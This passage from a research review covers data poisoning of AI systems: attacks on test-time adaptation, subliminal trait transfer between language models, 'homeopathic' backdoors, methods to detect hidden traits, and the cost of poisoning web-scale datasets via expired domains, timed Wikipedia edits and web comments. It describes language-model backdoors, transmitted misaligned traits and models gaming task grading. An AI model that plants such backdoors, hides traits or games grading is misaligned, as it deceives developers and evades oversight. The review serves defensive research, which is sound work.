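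Su and colleagues also designed an attack that makes the network confidently wrong, which is harder to filter out because confident answers do not look suspicious. The attack works only if the perturbed pictures still resemble ordinary ones in the network's internal representation. TENT's error was 54.07% when they did and 20.22% when this condition was dropped, hardly different from its error with no attack.

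A developer can block most of the damage with fairly simple measures. Su and colleagues added them to the simple method one at a time:

| Safeguards | Error under the confident attack | Error under the uncertain attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.07% | 73.86% |
| Ignore pictures with uncertain answers | 46.24% | 35.86% |
| Also require similar answers when the picture is randomly altered | 24.01% | 20.05% |
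| Also let a slow-moving average of past weights guide the updates | 20.22% | 19.76% |

With all three, the error was close to that of an unattacked classifier. The attacks were not designed to get around this combination, so an attacker who knew about it might do better. Simple adaptation can also fail without an attack. On a harder set of pictures with 100 labels, TENT had an error rate of 60.25%, compared with 46.23% without adaptation. Error-maximising noise happened to reduce TENT's error rate to 33.87%.

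Other remedies protect the averages. Wu and colleagues mixed the batch's averages with those from training, and in some of the last layers used only the training averages. With 20 malicious pictures in the batch, this lowered the attack's success rate on an ordinary network from 100% to about 50%, with very little loss of accuracy. *MedBN* (2024) uses the median instead of the mean, since a few extreme values barely change the median. MedBN can be added to most adaptation methods, and in the paper's tests, earlier defences had only a limited effect.

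An attacker does not need to control when the poisoned pictures arrive. *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (2023) reports that they still reduced accuracy substantially when scattered at random through a stream of ordinary ones. In one test, 100 poisoned pictures reduced accuracy by 22.60%.

*Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) describes a more recent attack that avoids a general fall in accuracy, which would be likely to attract attention. The attacker uses the adaptation process to make a clean classifier misclassify inputs that carry a trigger while treating other inputs much as before. The result behaves like a backdoor, although the attacker never had access to the original training or its data. Checking the model before release cannot find this weakness because the attacker plants it afterwards.

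### Learning one task after another

Continual learning is a slower version of the same process. A developer keeps training a model on new tasks while trying to stop it from forgetting the old ones. One approach, EWC, limits changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. Another, iCaRL, stores some earlier examples and trains the model on them again.

*Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) compared the two by splitting CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 labels, into 100 tasks each. When ten randomly chosen tasks contained poisoned data, iCaRL did better than EWC. When attacks were frequent, iCaRL did significantly worse than methods that limit changes to the weights. This is probably because clean stored examples help a model recover from an occasional attack, while frequent attacks fill the store with poisoned examples that the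 model then learns from repeatedly. The paper's defence scores how suspicious each new task looks. Adding it to EWC made EWC recover faster from occasional attacks, including ones that overall accuracy would not have revealed.

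## Traits passed on through text that looks unrelated

A language model can acquire a trait from text that looks unrelated to it, even when nobody designed the text to pass it on. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. They instructed one model to love owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a second model on the lists. The second model came to prefer owls too. Later papers have repeated the experiment and proposed several explanations that only partly agree.

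### The number experiment

The teacher and the student start as copies of the same model. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. Give the teacher a system prompt (standing instructions that precede a conversation) saying that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time.
2. Ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
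3. Discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. Fine-tune the student on the remaining answers, usually about 10,000, without the cat prompt.
5. Ask the student what its favourite animal is.

The original team found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but in the smaller open model Qwen2.5-7B they found it only for cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) note in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that it also occurs when the teacher writes computer code or step-by-step reasoning. Harmful traits, such as a general tendency towards malicious answers, can also be passed on.

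This is an effect on learning, because the student's weights have changed and the questions about animals contain none of the numbers. Reading the numbers without training on them is not enough. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) reports that the original team also put hundreds or thousands of the lists into a model's context, and the model could not identify the trait.

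Unlike a perturbation, the signal is not optimised, and there is no unaltered version of the lists to compare them with. The cat prompt slightly changes how likely the teacher is to write each number, and the student learns from these changes much as a classifier learns from non-robust features.

Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, calculated a model's average loss on lists from teachers prompted to love one of four animals. The loss was 0.516 with the model's usual system prompt and 0.410 with the teacher's prompt. The teacher's prompt therefore made the lists noticeably more probable, although a reader could not see this from any single list.

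### Why shared starting weights matter

The original study included a theorem, which Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, use as a starting point. It states that a small enough gradient step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights towards the teacher's. A simple case shows why. Suppose the student has weights θ₀ and the teacher has weights θ₀ + Δ, where Δ is small. Let J be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs on some input change with its weights. The two models' outputs differ by about JΔ, and a step of size η that reduces half the squared difference changes the student's weights by

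ηJᵀJΔ

The inner product of this change with Δ is η‖JΔ‖², which is never negative, so the student cannot move away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. If the student starts from unrelated weights, a different matrix relates its weights to its outputs, and the guarantee no longer holds.

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) analyses an extreme case with handwritten digits. The classifier has ten outputs for the digits and some extra "ghost" outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learns to classify digits, which also changes its ghost outputs because all the outputs share the earlier layers. A student with the same starting weights as the teacher then learns only to match the teacher's ghost outputs on pictures of random noise. It never receives a digit or a label during training, yet it classifies digits much better than chance. The paper proves that,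 in an idealised version with a single training step, the effect on the student's digit scores cannot oppose the correct answer. Its experiments confirm that the shared starting weights are essential.

The theorem does not fully explain the number experiment. A teacher with a system prompt has the same weights as the student, so Δ is zero and the student's weights have nothing to move towards. The student has to reproduce the effect of the prompt by changing its weights.

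### One direction in the activations

Blank and colleagues argue that the student does this by learning a steering vector. As a model processes text, its layers pass on long lists of numbers called activations. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that changes the model's behaviour when someone adds it to the activations. Blank and colleagues calculated one such vector for the teacher and one for the student:

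v_teacher = average over x of [h(trait prompt, x) − h(neutral prompt, x)]

v_student = average over x of [h_student(neutral prompt, x) − h(neutral prompt, x)]

Here x is a request for numbers, h gives the original model's activations, and h_student gives the trained student's. The two vectors became closely aligned during training. In a student trained on numbers from a teacher with a neutral prompt, the alignment stayed at about 0.1, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction.

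Alignment alone would not show that the vectors cause the preference, so Blank and colleagues intervened on them:

- When they removed v_teacher from the teacher's activations but kept the animal prompt, the resulting numbers transmitted almost none of the preference.
- When they added v_teacher to a model without the prompt, its numbers transmitted the preference.
- Adding v_student to the original model made it express the preference without any training.
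- Undoing the student's change along v_student removed over half of the preference.

The vectors also help predict which preferences will transfer. Across 16 animals, how well v_teacher steered Qwen2.5-7B correlated with how strongly the student acquired the preference, with a coefficient of 0.752. Students did not acquire the preference for the four animals where steering had no effect (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs).

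This is good causal evidence, but adding the single direction v_student did not reproduce all of the trained student's preference for cats. The results were also less clear after ten passes through the training data than after two.

Hadley and Gultepe obtained a conflicting result with Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They gave some teachers a system prompt and steered others with a vector. Students of steered teachers imitated the vector, even at the layer where it had been added, but students of prompted teachers did not, although they acquired the preference. Different measurements may explain part of the conflict. Blank and colleagues compared the student with the shift the prompt caused, while Hadley and Gultepe used a vector from requests to talk about the animal. But when Hadley and Gultepe trained only a steering vector on the prompted teachers' numbers, it did not reliably transmit the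 preference, and the difference in measurements cannot explain that result.

### Low-rank fine-tuning and the system prompt

Most of these experiments do not retrain all the student's weights. They use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes each weight matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices whose product it adds:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

The rank r is the number of columns in B and rows in A, and α sets the strength of the change. For a 3,584 by 3,584 matrix, rank 8 leaves 57,344 numbers to train instead of 12.8 million.

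Nief and colleagues found that the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Preferences for cats transferred best at rank 8 and preferences for eagles at rank 64. The original study used only rank 8, which may be why so few animal preferences transferred in its Qwen experiments.

The system prompt mattered just as much. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned student models on numbers generated by a teacher model that preferred wolves, using a system prompt that named the model as either Qwen or ChatGPT. They then tested the students with the same prompt or a different one. The baseline preference for wolves was 8.9%.

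| Prompt in fine-tuning | Prompt in the test | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 20.8% | 50.4% | 22.0% |
| Qwen | None | 12.9% | 12.9% | 10.7% |
| Qwen | ChatGPT | 18.8% | 19.9% | 15.5% |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 97.9% | 95.7% | 17.9% |
| ChatGPT | Qwen | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0.6% |

When the researchers applied the low-rank change only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt, most of the effect remained for cats and eagles, but very little remained when they applied it everywhere except that word. The system prompt therefore works much like an accidental trigger, except that a default prompt is present in most ordinary conversations.

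Subliminal learning in language models is certainly fragile, but Nief and colleagues' conclusion that it is an artifact of low-rank fine-tuning seems too strong. Consistent with that conclusion, Blank and colleagues found no transfer in three language models when they trained all the weights. However, *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports the effect at every rank tested, from 1 to 64, and with full fine-tuning, although in most of the full runs it vanished as training continued. Small digit classifiers also show the effect without low-rank training.

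Transfer also depends on how the training steps are calculated. Blank and colleagues found no transfer with plain gradient descent, even when the student fitted the numbers about as well. A few weights had very large gradients, which drowned out the faint signal. Adam, a common method that scales the step for each weight separately, prevented this.

### Which numbers matter

In other explanations, particular tokens carry the signal. Tokens are the words, word fragments or digits that a model processes one at a time. In 2025, Zur and colleagues proposed that some tokens are "entangled", so that raising the probability of "owl" also raises that of "087", and vice versa. Schrodi and colleagues then found that a preference still transfers when the training data contain no entangled tokens. They traced most of the effect to a small set of "divergence tokens", where teachers with different preferences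 would write different numbers. Hiding these tokens from training eliminated the effect.

Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, compared token-based and activation-based measures on the same students. They measured how much numbers from each teacher changed the student's probability of naming each of 30 related answers, such as 30 colours. They then tested which measures predicted those changes in 12 settings:

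| Measure | Correlation with transfer |
|---|---|
| How similarly two traits shift the probabilities of numbers | 0.28 to 0.72 |
| How well the teacher's steering vector promotes the answer | 0.35 to 0.81 |
| Two measures based on entangled tokens | −0.13 to 0.44 |

Steering was the better predictor in all 12 settings, but overall shifts in the numbers also predicted fairly well. This supports a compromise in which the teacher's activations determine the shifts and the student learns from those shifts. The result weakly supports entangled tokens.

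In the same experiments, the student often picked up a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own. Training on numbers from a teacher that preferred emerald could raise the probability of "green" more than that of "emerald". In 75.3% of 900 comparisons, another answer gained more probability than the teacher's preferred answer, so a developer who tests only for the teacher's exact trait could miss the change.

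Hadley and Gultepe believe that the link between animals and numbers is an accident of the model's weights and has no basis in meaning. They tested this by adding random noise to a model's weights and using the noisy copy as both teacher and student. The noise made the change in preference 1.9 times larger in Gemma and 1.3 times larger in Llama. If the link depended on associations such as cats having nine lives, noise should have weakened it. They added noise in only one way, so other explanations remain possible. Zhao and Zhong's clusters of related traits count against the further suggestion that similar prompts need not produce similar data. Both findings can hold if similar prompts cause similar activations and accidental connections turn those into similar shifts in the numbers.

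### Why the student needs so many examples

Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, asked why transfer usually takes many thousands of lists. They used teachers with a known steering vector and trained students to recover it, keeping the rest of the model fixed. Some students learned from the numbers the teacher had written, as usual, and others from the probabilities the teacher had given to every possible token. Students trained on the full probabilities recovered the vector almost perfectly from a few hundred lists, while those trained only on the written numbers did clearly worse even after tens of thousands.

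The lists therefore contain the trait long before the student can learn it reliably. Some parts of the steering vector strongly affect which numbers the teacher writes, while others hardly do. Let λ be the strength of this effect for one part. After k training steps of size η, the student has recovered a share of about

1 − (1 − ηλ)ᵏ

of that part. Parts with a small λ take longest to recover. Sampling adds an error, because the student receives one randomly chosen number instead of the probabilities behind it. With N tokens of data, the variance of this error eventually approaches 1/(Nλ). A part with a λ a hundred times smaller thus takes roughly a hundred times as many steps and ends up with a hundred times the variance.

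Training longer on the same lists can increase the student's error. With 500 lists, the error was lowest after 100 steps and then rose, but with 8,000 lists it kept falling until step 880. Sampling new answers to the same 500 requests helped as much as adding new requests, which supports the view that random error, rather than missing information, limited the student. Chen and colleagues did not test teachers with system prompts or students that train more than one vector.

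Hu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about prompted teachers using a different method. They could often recover the trait from lists that had no visible effect on a student. Adding 16 random tokens or emojis to the student's system prompt in both training and testing made the effect much stronger, including in two Llama models that had previously shown very little of it. Training only the table that converts tokens into activations also helped. Both changes may make it easier for the student's weights to reproduce the effect of a prompt.

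These accounts mostly describe different stages of one process. The prompt shifts the teacher's activations, which shifts the probabilities of some of the numbers it generates. Given enough samples and a suitable training method, the student's weights change to reproduce the shift. The main open question is whether a single direction is enough to describe what the student learns from a prompted teacher.

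### Transfer between unrelated models

If the link between a trait and the numbers a model writes depends on that model's particular weights, another model should learn little from the same numbers. Blank and colleagues tested this by steering models with trait vectors and measuring whether their loss on a set of number lists fell. Steering Qwen with the vector for a trait helped it predict the lists it had written with that trait. Steering OLMo, an unrelated model, with its own vectors made it worse at predicting Qwen's lists. Two versions of OLMo could predict each other's lists, so the models must be closely related but need not be identical.

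Preference data are an exception. Each example contains a question x, a response y⁺ that a judge preferred and a response y⁻ that the judge rejected, and developers use such pairs to train models towards the preferred kind of answer. In 2026, Aden-Ali and colleagues introduced logit-linear selection, which picks pairs that fit a trait prompt s. It gives each pair the score

w = [log p(y⁺ | x, s) − log p(y⁻ | x, s)] − [log p(y⁺ | x) − log p(y⁻ | x)]

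where p is the probability according to a chosen model. If the prompt makes the preferred response three times as likely as the rejected one, and it was twice as likely before, the score is log 1.5, or about 0.41. The method adjusts the scores for length and keeps the highest.

Hu and colleagues gave a small OLMo model a prompt describing either a flatterer or an evil AI, and used it to select 25,000 of 740,000 pairs. They trained five models, four of them unrelated to the OLMo model, on the selected pairs. These pairs increased the intended trait more than randomly chosen pairs did. Aden-Ali and colleagues report that pairs selected this way look unrelated to the prompt.

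As in the experiment with medical scanners, the signal is in the choice of examples, and nobody alters their wording. It probably transfers more widely because natural responses differ in tone and meaning, which unrelated models represent in partly similar ways, while random numbers contain little beyond one model's quirks. Draganov and colleagues also found transfer between models when the teacher answers a broad range of questions.

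### Clean data that strengthens a poison

Clarke and colleagues found that poisoned data that taught a language model almost nothing on its own created a backdoor once they added clean data of the same kind. They call this homeopathic learning, after the pseudoscientific belief that diluting a remedy makes it stronger. In contrast, adding clean pictures to a training set usually weakens the effect of noise that makes pictures unlearnable.

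In Clarke and colleagues' main experiment, a teacher model instructed to answer only in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. A student model trained on these lists never answered in German. They then added to the training data 100,000 lists that the same teacher model had written without that instruction, for users with other names or no name. The new student answered in German 72.0% of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never on the control questions without that name.

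Three other experiments gave similar results:

| Poisoned data | Behaviour measured when the trigger is present | Poison alone | With clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists for "Michael" | Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Outdated bird names for "Michael" | Answers like someone from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Answers that cheat on tasks | Gives misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
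| Digits with a white patch and the label 7 | Labels other patched digits as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The third row matters most for safety. Its trigger is an inoculation prompt, which asks for bad behaviour during training so that the model won't show it without the prompt. The poisoned examples paired this prompt with a model gaming the grading of small tasks, and the clean examples paired an ordinary prompt with normal answers. When all 970 examples were poisoned, 6.7% of the student's answers to general questions were misaligned under the inoculation prompt, compared with 4.3% for the untrained model. When only 20% were poisoned, the rate was 15.7% under the inoculation prompt and 4.5% under the ordinary one. These are the highest rates during each run, so they are slightly biased towards a large effect.

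Only the number experiment is strictly subliminal. In the others, a reader could recognise the cheating, the wrong labels, the white patches and perhaps the old bird names. But those other experiments show that homeopathic learning does not require a teacher and student with shared weights.

Clarke and colleagues explain it with a regression model. In the poisoned data, the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (the name Michael) always occur together, so either could account for the German. Training favours small changes to the weights, and linking German to the task takes a smaller change because the task makes up much more of the input than the name does. This link has no effect on ordinary questions, which do not ask for lists. Clean lists rule it out by showing the task without German, so German is linked to the name instead.

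In the model, the share of the trait that appears in ordinary conversations with the trigger is

L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n_c))

where nₚ and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c set how strongly training resists attributing the trait to the task and to the trigger. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L ≈ 0.03. Adding 100,000 perfectly matched clean examples raises it to 0.76, while unrelated examples (q = 0) leave it unchanged.

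The experiments mostly fit this. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from all the prompts, German answers fell to 0% in all nine settings they tested. General instruction data could not replace the clean number lists, though in the cheating experiment one such collection still raised misalignment to 9.7%. Longer training did not explain the result either, since even twenty times as many poisoned lists, without clean ones, produced at most 4.0% German answers in Qwen3-8B. However, Gemma-3-4b learned to answer in German from about 50,000 poisoned lists alone, which the formula does not explain.

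A developer could therefore train a test model on a suspicious batch, find nothing wrong, and still end up with a backdoor after mixing the batch into a larger collection. Apart from the digit classifier, Clarke and colleagues tested only two small language models, and they do not know whether the effect occurs when a model trains from scratch.

### Finding a hidden trait

If no word in the data expresses a trait, removing suspicious words cannot reveal it. In the original study, asking other language models to inspect the data did not help either. Researchers have therefore looked for the trait in how a model responds to the data.

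Hu and colleagues search for a system prompt that would make the data probable. They prove that, with unlimited and unfiltered data, the teacher's own prompt gives the lowest possible loss, and under mild conditions no other prompt does as well. Trying every prompt is impossible, so their method, SALVE, first trains 128 artificial tokens to lower the loss on the data when used in place of the system prompt. It then prompts the model to put those tokens into words, and builds a readable prompt sentence by sentence, keeping the versions with the lowest loss.

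SALVE was tested on numbers generated by teacher models with a preference for cats, dogs, eagles or owls, and 18 of the 20 prompts it recovered named the right animal. An earlier method that also asks the model to describe artificial tokens got 17 of 20 right, while seven other prompt-search methods never named the animal. SALVE also worked on preference pairs that one model had selected and another had learned from. For almost all the models, at least one of three attempts produced a prompt from which an AI auditor could usually guess the trait. When the pairs were selected at random, the auditor almost never guessed it.

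The recovered prompts can include made-up details. For example, one that described flattery also included strong views on carbohydrates. Hu and colleagues tested only data they had built to contain a trait. A single prompt may also capture only the most obvious effect of a varied dataset.

Hadley and Gultepe found that the average gradient on numbers from a steered teacher pointed partly towards the teacher's steering vector, clearly in Gemma and less so in Llama. The method failed when the teacher was prompted instead of steered. It also required a list of candidate vectors, and the researchers doubt they could have identified the animals without one.

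Egan and colleagues developed a method, STIFLE, for a developer who suspects a teacher but does not know what trait to look for. The developer has the teacher write several datasets for different tasks, fine-tunes a separate copy of the original model on each, and compares the changes in the weights. The skills that the copies learn should vary with the task, while the trait should change all of them in much the same way. STIFLE therefore looks for the most consistent change, not the largest:

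û = S⁻¹Δ̄ / ‖S⁻¹Δ̄‖

Δ̄ is the average change in the weights, and S measures how the changes vary between tasks. Suppose a skill moves the weights by 10 on average with a variance of 25, and a trait moves them by 2 with a variance of 0.1. If the two changes vary independently and are at right angles, the method divides each average by its variance. The skill then scores 0.4 and the trait scores 20, even though the skill moved the weights five times as far on average.

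The developer can exaggerate the change along û, identify the trait from the model's answers, and then remove that change from the weights. In tests with animal preferences in Qwen2.5-7B, Egan and colleagues recovered the preferences without naming them in advance and suppressed them with almost no loss of performance on the tasks. STIFLE returns a direction even when there is no trait, so a person still has to interpret the result. It also cannot separate a trait from a skill that depends on it. Because it needs several datasets from the same teacher, it is less useful than SALVE to someone who has only one file of unknown origin.

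## What this means for the threat model of systems in use

A threat model describes who might attack a system, what they can access and know, and what they want. Someone who wants to alter what a system learns has to get data into its training set, and in most of the experiments described so far, the attacker had that access from the start. How far those experiments apply to systems in use depends on who can supply the training data and whether anyone inspects it before training.

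### Who writes the data and who checks it

Outside data can reach a system's weights by at least six routes:

| Route | Who can write to it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Web scraping | Site owners, people who comment on pages, anyone who buys an expired web address | The crawler's operator and the model's developer, mostly with automatic filters |
| Purchased or shared datasets | The contractors or volunteers who make them, and whoever publishes the files | The buyer or downloader, if anyone |
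| User feedback | Users whose conversations or ratings the developer trains on | The developer |
| Outputs of other models | Whoever runs the model that writes the data | The developer, who may read the text and find nothing wrong |
| Robot demonstrations | The people who operate the robot or edit the recordings | Whoever assembles the collection, ideally by replaying the movements |
| Updates after release | Anyone who can submit an input | Often nobody, because the system updates itself |

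Developers first pretrain a language model on general text, mostly from the web, and then fine-tune it on smaller datasets and on people's ratings of its answers. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) records which of these stages each attack targets, and whether the attacker only supplies data or also trains the model. An attacker who trains the model has far more control than one who posts text online.

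A developer who starts from someone else's weights also inherits the effects of the data they were trained on. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) treats poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) as supply-chain attacks that can lead coding agents to run malicious code.

### The cost of altering a web-scale dataset

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini et al., 2023) describes two ways an outsider could get poisoned data into a large training dataset.

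One attack exploits image collections that are distributed only as lists of web addresses and captions, which leaves each developer to download the pictures afresh. When a domain name on the list expires, anyone can buy it and serve different pictures to later downloaders. At 2023 prices, control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures, cost $60 a year. Another collection, COYO-700M, was already vulnerable on the day of its release. Researchers bought some of the expired domains and logged the requests to see whether people still downloaded pictures from such lists. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

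The other way exploits Wikipedia's regular snapshots, which developers use for training. Editors usually undo vandalism quickly, but a bad edit made just before the snapshot stays in it permanently. Wikipedia copied its articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could estimate when most articles would be copied, to within about half an hour. Carlini and colleagues calculated that well-timed edits could have altered 6.5% of English articles in the snapshot. In the other languages they studied, the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. They don't expect an attacker to alter that many, since Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and bans vandals.

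Web comments are a third way in. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance that a comment ends up in a training set. They found comments on 3.4% of a sample of crawled pages. When they inserted their own text in place of those comments, 71.9% of it survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of the resulting pages passed the filters of an open training collection:

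0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

An attacker who wants 250 poisoned pages in the final collection would therefore have to try about 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated software. Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of pages is more than Wikipedia's share of a recent collection, but an attacker would reach that share only by trying every page in the crawl. They ran the tests on stored pages and private copies of websites, so the estimate does not account for any spam protection on real sites. Advertisements, which also let outsiders put text on other people's pages, did not work because the stored pages did not contain their text.

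None of these attacks requires an imperceptible change. Carlini and colleagues note that stealth matters much less for data that nobody curates. Stealth would matter more if developers checked downloaded pictures with a perceptual hash, a short code meant to stay the same for pictures that look alike. An attacker could then perturb a picture so that it passes the check and still poisons the model.

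### The 250-document result

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data. Researchers used to describe poison as a share, which made large models look safer because an attacker would have to plant more text to reach the same share of a larger collection. The team trained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The aim was to create a backdoor that made the model write gibberish after the trigger.

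The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents but failed with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

These documents are not imperceptible, since anyone who opened one would see a strange phrase followed by nonsense. They could escape notice only because nobody reads most of a collection that size. *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* (Anand, 2026) makes the same point. The result shows how little data an attacker needs, but we can't infer from it that equally few documents would work if the signal were hidden.

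Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed. An attacker might infiltrate the outside contractors who often supply fine-tuning data, though Souly and colleagues say researchers have studied this possibility less than attacks through the web.

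They did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In a separate experiment with a backdoor that switched the model's language, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that a model's sensitivity to poison depends on its size and on how far training has progressed.

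Graf and colleagues tested whether poison that is easier to overlook survives later training. Their texts were short questions and answers that favoured one company over another, such as on which make of car handles rough roads better. When these texts made up 0.001% of the training data, a model with 1.3 billion weights preferred the favoured company in 63.7% of comparisons, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After ordinary fine-tuning, the figures were 53.6% and 51.3%. The effect persisted more strongly in the smallest model they tested, so their experiments give little support to the idea that 250 comments could bias a large commercial assistant.

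Both groups cite work by Bouaziz and colleagues (2025) that comes closer to a hidden signal in pretraining text. It optimises texts so that a model learns a chosen response to a secret prompt, although neither appears in the training data.

### Matching attacks to routes

The experiments in earlier sections need very different kinds of access:

| Attack | Likely route | Access | Knowledge of the victim | Share of data | Success outside the laboratory |
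|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise that stops learning | Web scraping | One's own pictures | None of the weights; a surrogate is enough | Nearly all pictures of a class or person | Not shown |
| Chosen error on one picture | Shared datasets, web scraping | Up to half the pictures in a class | Network design helps a great deal | 0.05–1% | Partly: about 15% in researchers' test of a Google training service |
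| Wrong concept in an image generator | Web scraping | Pictures with accurate captions | A similar encoder | About 100 pictures per concept in fine-tuning | Tool in public use; no confirmed effect |
| Trait hidden in text | Outputs of other models | Control of the teacher | Same or closely related starting weights | Usually the whole fine-tuning set | Not shown |
| Faint changes to game screens | Observations during training | Live access to the screens | The agent's current weights | 5–25% | Not shown |
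| Unusual starting pose as trigger | Robot demonstrations | Recordings, including the movements | None of the weights | 10% | Physical robot arm, in a laboratory |
| Perturbed inputs to an adapting classifier | Updates after release | Inputs submitted alongside other people's | Current weights, or those at release | 16% of a batch in one attack | Not shown |
| Visible gibberish documents | Web scraping | Ability to publish text | None | 0.00016% of tokens | Not shown |

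The attack with the smallest share in the table is one that anyone could see. Attacks with faint signals usually require access to a large part of one class, the victim's weights, or a closely related model. An attacker is more likely to have that kind of access to a small fine-tuning dataset than to the whole web.

### Incidents

No publicly confirmed case seems to exist in which an imperceptible signal changed the weights of a deployed system. Carlini and colleagues searched two image collections for domains that had changed hands and then served different pictures. In the smaller collection, they found one match, a domain reseller that returned an advertisement for every request. In LAION-400M, where about 175 million pictures had changed since release, they checked a few thousand domains and found nothing malicious.

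This is weak evidence that no attack has happened. A targeted attack leaves ordinary accuracy unchanged, and few companies publish their training data.

The known incidents involved visible content. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay in 2016, 16 hours after launch, because it began posting offensive messages. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) attributes this to its interactions with troll users. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reported that an online group had got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to repeat a false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies. A search summary can pick up a falsehood from pages it retrieves when someone asks a question, so the incident isn't evidence that any weights changed.

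People are trying to poison training data. A project called Poison Fountain asks website owners to feed crawlers text and code with deliberate errors. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) described the project in January, when it was unclear how many owners would join or whether developers could filter out the data.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, have since traced where such material goes. In the first half of 2026, Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, stored 564 distinct documents from three sites that run tools of this kind. They also searched over 443 million documents in FineWeb, a training collection built from the archive, and found one page generated by Nepenthes, a tool designed to waste crawlers' time in an endless maze of nonsense. They did not train a model on any of this material, so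 they have shown that it can reach a training set but not that it affects what a model learns.

### Defences at training time

Defences against adversarial examples usually clean or reject a suspicious input, or make the network's answer more stable when the input changes slightly. Cleaning inputs doesn't help when the network mislabels an unaltered picture because of its weights. Cleaning can help against a backdoor, but only if it disrupts the trigger.

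The defender has one advantage at training time, because the attacker has to act first. As Souly and colleagues point out, the defender can then inspect both the data and the trained model. Few organisations can do both. According to *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), defences during and after training need access to the model's weights, and those applied afterwards also need a small set of clean data. A business that rents access to someone else's model therefore depends on the supplier for these defences.

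**Provenance records** document where each item came from and whether it has changed. A publisher can list a cryptographic hash of every picture, which is a code that changes if any bit of the file changes, and downloaders can discard files that no longer match. After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers, six of the collections they had studied began to publish such hashes. This fully prevents the attack that uses expired domains, but it also discards much of the data. When Carlini and colleagues checked a collection of 3.3 million pictures from 2018, 2.9 million were still online and only 1.1 million still matched. Most of the others had probably changed for harmless reasons, such as resizing. Hashes also don't help if a picture was already poisoned when the publisher first collected it.

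For Wikipedia, delaying the snapshot's release takes less work. If a snapshot included corrections that trusted editors made over the following day, it would exclude about 90% of the edits that editors eventually undo, compared with 50% if it included only corrections from the first five minutes. Graf and colleagues suggest giving less weight to pages where anyone can comment, or removing comments before training, but they did not measure how much either change would worsen a model.

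Filtering mostly catches text with an unusual form. Zhang and colleagues checked a sample of Poison Fountain's code by hand and found that 66.5% of the files contained errors such as broken logic. A standard filter for training code accepted 93.6% of the code, compared with 95.0% of real code. Formatting could matter more than meaning, since 91.9% of the nonsense pages they built passed FineWeb's filters when each paragraph ended with a full stop, and 16.4% when it didn't. A stricter set of filters let through 0.1% of Poison Fountain's text, but also only 0.2% of genuine technical documentation.

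Inspecting training data more carefully would not catch everything. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports that poisoning can survive defences applied to the data, and Anthropic showed in October 2026 that training data can pass content screening and still make a model misaligned.

Developers can process the data to try to destroy the signal. Compression and similar methods remove some kinds of noise from pictures. For text, a developer can have another model rewrite each document. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed gibberish and repeated instructions but preserved about two thirds of the planted opinions. Rewriting is meant to preserve meaning, so it also preserves naturally written false claims.

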